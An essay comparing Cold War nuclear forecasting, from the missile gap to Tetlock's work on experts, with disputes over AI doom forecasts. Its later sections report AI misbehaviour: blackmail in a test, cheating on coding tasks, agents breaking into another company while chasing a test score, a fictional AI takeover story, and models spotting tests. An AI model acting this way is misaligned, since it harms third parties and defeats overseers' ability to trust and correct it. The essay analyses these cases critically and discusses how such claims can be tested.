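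Enthoven was an economist in his early thirties. According to American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, he had spent 1956 to 1960 at RAND, doing contract research for the Air Force. TIME's *Defense*, a profile from his Pentagon years, called him the whizziest of McNamara's "whiz kids" and explained that when they spoke of an officer's "experience", they often meant emotion. McNamara had cancelled the Skybolt missile on his advice, for a net saving of $2 billion, and his recommendations had cut an estimated $10 billion from the B-70 bomber programme.

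Enthoven's retort was a fair answer to anyone who claimed authority from experience of nuclear war, because nobody had that experience. It didn't give him any more authority than the general. Some judgements about nuclear war could still be better than others. A general might know how long crews take to get bombers into the air and how often orders go astray, while an economist might know how to compare the costs of two forces.

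His own best results were about things that people could check without fighting a war. He told WGBH that the US Army wanted 45,000 men for each division in wartime, counting supporting troops, and that Soviet divisions were considerably less than half as large. The official totals implied about 11,400 men for each Soviet division and 62,500 for each American one, and that difference alone should have made analysts doubt that the divisions were comparable.

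### The missile gap

The defense intellectuals also made a serious mistake about something that could be counted, the number of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of what became known as the "missile gap". By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, which was the danger Wohlstetter had described.

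Daniel Ellsberg, then a young RAND analyst, recalled in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that nearly everyone there was obsessed with this problem. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. Neither he nor Enthoven joined RAND's very generous pension plan, because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

In 1961 a new intelligence estimate reached the Pentagon. By Ellsberg's account, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, and the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

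Counting missiles requires no experience of nuclear war, so inexperience can't explain this error. Secrecy and Khrushchev's bluff made the missiles hard to count, and a high number seemed natural to people who believed Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack. The government also had no good way to settle disagreements. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalls that the Air Force and the CIA had prepared two different estimates, with no central director of intelligence over them. He didn't understand this until later.

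American intelligence had made a similar mistake in the mid-1950s, when it predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 bombers of its own. The Soviet Union had about 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. Experts had also underestimated the Soviet Union, whose first atomic test, in 1949, came years earlier than most of them had expected. An analyst who remembered these cases in 1958 should have allowed for anything from a handful of Soviet missiles to several hundred.

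Ellsberg concluded that the new missile count had virtually demolished the premise that Soviet leaders were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. He reasoned that if they had wanted to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, the years from 1959 to 1962 were their only chance to build enough missiles to do it, and they had not taken it. This conclusion goes a little too far, because a government might also hold back if its first missiles were expensive and clumsy. Still, the count gave people checkable evidence about Soviet intentions, which they could not observe directly.

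By then the United States had already sped up its own missile programme. A claim that a rival is close to building a superintelligence could push a government to speed up its AI programme in the same way. Governments can check parts of this claim too, by looking at the rival's chips, electricity supply and published models, and they should do so before treating it as a reason to hurry.

### Failed forecasts and useful scenarios

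The historian Matthew Connelly and nine of his students used Enthoven's retort as the title of their history of Cold War forecasting, *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* (Kaufman, Paine and colleagues, 2012). They observe that governments have spent far more on predicting the future than on official histories of the past. According to Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, the forecasters got many of the biggest questions wrong and failed even to imagine that the Cold War might end.

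After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, American intelligence tried to work out the "moment of maximum danger", when Soviet leaders would feel strong enough to launch a surprise attack. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 surprised the CIA, as did the intervention of Chinese and Soviet forces that November. Alarmed officials moved their estimate of the date earlier. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, put it only eight months away, and he and others talked of attacking first.

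No attack came, but the United States had meanwhile begun an enormous military build-up, so Vandenberg could have said that the build-up prevented one. Warnings that lead to precautions are hard to judge for this reason. In this case, the Soviet archives eventually opened after the Cold War, and scholars found no plans for a surprise attack on the United States. Soviet planners had assumed that the Americans would be the aggressors. If warnings about AI lead developers to take precautions and no takeover follows, there may be no archive to show whether the precautions were necessary.

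Armed services could also bias a forecast in favour of the weapons they wanted. Most early war games suggested that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers on the ground, which was bad news for the Strategic Air Command. In 1960 the command won responsibility for the national plan for nuclear war. It then ran computer simulations in which the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines showed new weaknesses, which strengthened the case for buying more bombers. The designers of these simulations had little to lose by favouring their own service, because no war was going to reveal the bias.

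Even so, Kaufman and colleagues think the forecasts and scenarios were invaluable, because leaders learned from them that nuclear war was unthinkable. In 1953 Eisenhower spent a day listening to three teams of experts argue for competing strategies. He came away largely convinced that a preventive war was out of the question, even though many strategists favoured one, and remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. Schelling's Berlin games persuaded American officials that they would not be willing to fight a nuclear war over the city.

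There is fairly good evidence that these exercises influenced the people who took part. It is much harder to show that anticipating the future "is what kept the Cold War cold", in the summary's words, because nobody can know what the same leaders would have done without the exercises. Eisenhower had also commanded the Allied armies in Europe and had seen a conquered continent. That experience may have prompted his question about what to do with a ruined world as much as the three teams did. If so, Enthoven's retort is weaker, because a general's experience of ordinary war was relevant.

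### Confidence without feedback

In *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, a study for the think tank New America, Scoblic (2023) explains why nuclear experts find it hard to improve. A doctor who misreads a symptom usually finds out, but feedback in international politics is late and vague, and for nuclear war there has been none. Scoblic quotes the historian Francis Gavin's three basic data points: two atomic bombs used in war, nine states with nuclear weapons, and no nuclear wars. Scoblic thinks analysts still can't say whether deterrence is robust or fragile, or whether small nuclear weapons make it stronger or weaker.

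Several important scholars have told Gavin that they know all they need to know about how deterrence works. In the 1980s, opponents of Ronald Reagan's arms build-up were convinced that it would cause a nuclear war, and its supporters were certain that only the build-up would prevent one. A RAND report from later in the decade criticized the debaters' assertions as "untested and untestable". Scoblic found nuclear experts in the 2020s still making much the same arguments, and one told him that deterrence theory hadn't changed in 70 years.

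That dispute led the psychologist Philip Tetlock to study how accurate political experts are. He asked them whether many different events would happen, so that he could check their answers. Events that experts called 100 per cent certain happened only 80 per cent of the time, and on the whole the experts did no better than well-informed amateurs or simple formulas that extended existing trends. Experts who moved between several ideas and kept asking how they might be wrong, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea.

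A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who says 100 per cent about events that happen 80 per cent of the time gets an average score of 0.20. Saying 80 per cent would have brought it down to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16, and answering 50 per cent to everything would give 0.25. Overconfidence of this size therefore costs a forecaster surprisingly little over many ordinary questions. It is much more dangerous in a government that has staked its cities on a single answer.

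Tetlock's method can't directly grade a forecast of nuclear war or an AI takeover, but it might help show whose judgement to trust. It is more useful if the people who disagree about the final event also disagree about earlier ones. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 per cent and another puts it at 30, but both expect the same progress in AI over the next three years. They should get about the same score whatever happens. If one does better, that person has probably been more careful or knows more about the industry. That justifies somewhat more trust, but someone who is good at forecasting test scores and chip sales may have no special insight into a superintelligence's goals.

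### "Stability" and the people who used the word

Experts who cannot be proved wrong have more room to follow their own interests. Benjamin Wilson (2025) argues in the history *Strange stability* that many of the scientists who advised the American government on arms control did so. In an excerpt from the book, Wilson traces the language of nuclear strategy to other fields. "Deterrence" came from criminology, where it described the effect of punishment on would-be criminals. Senator Brien McMahon, who had once headed the criminal division of the Justice Department, brought the term into the nuclear debate in 1951.

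Many American officials doubted at first that fear of punishment would deter Soviet leaders. William Borden, a law student who later became McMahon's assistant, pointed out in 1946 that it failed to stop ordinary pickpockets, let alone dictators. In 1954 the strategist William Kaufmann described deterrence as "a special kind of forecast" about costs and risks. By the mid-1950s, after Stalin had died and Soviet foreign policy had become milder, most commentators agreed that the Soviet Union could be deterred, although the theory had still not been tested.

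"Strategic stability" became the central idea of arms control soon afterwards. It meant that neither side would strike first, even in a crisis, because both could be sure of retaliating. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Benjamin Wilson says that analysts were calling for protected missiles and bombers before they had any theory of stability. They then applied the idea flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they favoured for other reasons.

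Both sides of an argument could use the word in its accepted sense. Supporters of a missile defence around silos can call it stabilizing because it protects the weapons needed for retaliation. The other government may call the same system destabilizing because it sees the beginning of a defence of cities, which would weaken its own ability to retaliate.

Wilson thinks the scientists' interests explain which arguments they preferred. Many of them represented weapons contractors and military laboratories, and they always recommended more research to make better weapons. They rejected disarmament partly on the grounds that the first country to rearm would gain a great advantage, which Wilson calls a very convenient argument for the organisations they represented.

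But a convenient argument can also be correct. Whether a country could secretly rearm depends on how well inspectors could find hidden bombs, not on who pays the person raising the question. RAND depended on Air Force contracts, yet Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force that a surprise attack could destroy its bomber bases. An expert's interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially if no event is likely to test it.

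The historian Barton Bernstein has disputed Wilson's account of two famous physicists, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. In 1968 they published an influential criticism of missile defence in Scientific American. Wilson claimed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026 that they had served the system they publicly criticized. In his April reply, *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) complains that Wilson reported presidential advisers as saying there were valid arguments, when they had said only that there "may be". Wilson also left out a warning, in a 1965 report by government advisers, that deploying a missile defence might leave the country worse off overall in the long term. And Garwin had not hidden his work. In a July 1969 letter opposing the Safeguard missile defence, he told every senator that he had helped to develop the concepts behind it.

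Bernstein's points about Garwin are strong, since Garwin told the whole Senate about his part in the programme and so could hardly have been concealing it. But they are objections to an article about two people, and they don't address most of the book's larger argument about institutions. Outsiders can't easily settle the rest, because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers for national security reasons and other historians can no longer check several of Wilson's sources in the archive.

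J. Nathan Matias, who studies the social effects of technology, applies the book's argument to AI in his 2026 blog post *Strange Stability*. He suspects that "safety" and "alignment" might now be words that insiders can define to suit themselves, as "stability" once was. He also wonders whether prominent people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to create something like the military-industrial complex, with secure jobs for themselves. He admits that researchers like him, who call for independent audits of existing AI systems, are making a financial argument too.

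One commentator suspects this, but he offers no evidence about anyone's motives. His point about words is easier to support. A company might call a model its best aligned yet because it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests, or did well in simulated conversations. A model could do all of these and still be unsafe if it had a real opportunity to take over. Readers can ask which tests the company used and what result would have made it withdraw the description.

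### Are arguments for AI doom unfalsifiable?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu attack Yudkowsky and Soares more directly. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. In an essay, they argue that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on a theory that no evidence could refute. S.K., a writer on the forum LessWrong, republished the essay with replies between the paragraphs.

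The Mechanize essay starts from the book's claim that AI trained by anything like today's methods will have alien goals. It argues that if this were true, existing models should already show it, yet millions of people use them every day, in situations their training never covered, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendly talk is weak evidence, because developers trained it to talk that way. The essay objects that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour like this. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence the idea is absurd. The essay concludes that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable".

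S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that tried would gain nothing. This is a good answer to the complaint about missing plots, but it also reveals a weakness in the cookie analogy. There is a long record of people safely eating food that their colleagues could have poisoned, while AI systems have no such record of behaving well when they could have taken over.

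The charge is stronger against Yudkowsky and Soares's use of evidence. They list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's Grok, and say these are just what their theory predicts. Mechanize answers that all six are human faults, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better. S.K. counters that some models have shown an obsession with spirals, which is hard to call human, and that human-like drives would be little comfort, given what some human societies have done. Each side can explain the list because neither said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour its theory ruled out.

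Clean test runs lower the odds that a model is badly aligned, if only slightly. Good behaviour must likewise count against the theory that models have alien drives if bad behaviour counts as evidence for it.

It is therefore important to distinguish a claim whose final outcome nobody can test in advance from a claim that makes no predictions along the way:

| Claim | Could anyone settle it before the event? | What could count against it earlier? |
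|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union will have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1961 | Yes | A count of the missiles |
| A limited nuclear war would stay limited | No | Very little in peacetime |
| Superintelligence built by today's methods would kill everyone | No | Trained goals that reliably carry over to new situations |
| Developers can make AI safe step by step | Not completely | Serious failures that grow more common or harder to notice |

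Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion can't be tested safely, but parts of their case can. In their book's story about a fictional AI called Sable, the developers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. Kraus objects to these assumptions, and people can compare them with real events. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents within days, but this is only modest evidence against the story because those agents had made little effort to hide.

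Kraus also thinks Yudkowsky was too confident when he told a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. For that to happen, alignment must prove too hard, a misaligned AI must win, and nothing people do beforehand must change the outcome, and Kraus considers all three questions unsettled. If each of these had a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the combined probability would be about 73 per cent. To reach 99.5 per cent, each would need to be about 99.8 per cent likely. Sceptics should be careful with this calculation, because anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability.

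### Asking the same of optimists

Mechanize expects AI to become safe the way cars and aircraft did, through many versions, tests and corrections. It thinks AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. As evidence, it says OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

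The earlier dispute over what work on weaker systems can show applies here too, but it is also unclear what would change the authors' minds. They can say that correction works if incidents become rarer, and that people are noticing problems in time to fix them if incidents become more serious. To avoid the fault they find in Yudkowsky and Soares, they would have to predict a specific result in advance. For example, they might predict that the rate of severe misconduct per million hours of agents' work will halve with every generation, and that developers will notice nine in ten incidents within a day.

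They also claim that, with modern training methods, "you do get what you train for". They write that someone who grows up in a society that condemns lending at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too. S.K. objects that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly, with much less success. In the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to pass a test. This looks like a failure to get what the developers wanted, but the developers had rewarded high scores, and the agents were pursuing a high score. Both sides can cite the incident as support unless they explain beforehand whether "what you train for" means the developers' intention or the score.

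An optimist who puts the risk at 1 per cent is also making a strong claim. It may be right, but its supporters can't defend it just by showing that the argument for doom is unproven. Kraus similarly writes that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

### What to ask of untested experts

Nuclear strategists and AI researchers can't show a record of success with nuclear war or a first critical try at alignment, but they can state their assumptions clearly enough for others to change them. Bunn and Tsipis did this for an attack on missile silos, so a reader who disagreed with one of their figures could see how much it affected the result. Someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover could likewise give separate figures for how hard alignment is, how well a misaligned system could hide, and how much warning people would get.

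Experts can also make predictions with dates, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did in *AI 2027*. The most useful predictions are about events on which competing theories disagree. Two experts with opposite views of alignment could agree on a test that gives a model a tempting chance to cheat, and each could write down beforehand how often they expect it to cheat. They would also have to agree on what to conclude if the model seemed to recognise the test.

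Experts should disclose their interests when they give advice, as Garwin did in his letter to the Senate. On AI, this applies to company employees whose shares' value depends on the next model, campaigners whose organisations depend on donors' fears, and auditors who would be paid to inspect the models. Mechanize's founders begin their essay by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world, so readers at least know what the founders have at stake.

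Outside review is the most demanding of these requirements, because reviewers need the evidence as well as the conclusions. Bernstein asked whether anyone at the Bulletin had read the archival documents behind Wilson's article before publishing it. METR's investigators could read transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, so they reached different conclusions from the early press reports. Reviewers also need separate sources of information, as well as a separate employer. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA were separate organisations, and both expected hundreds of Soviet missiles. Another committee reading the same reports would probably have agreed with them. The estimate changed after American satellites began photographing Soviet missile sites.
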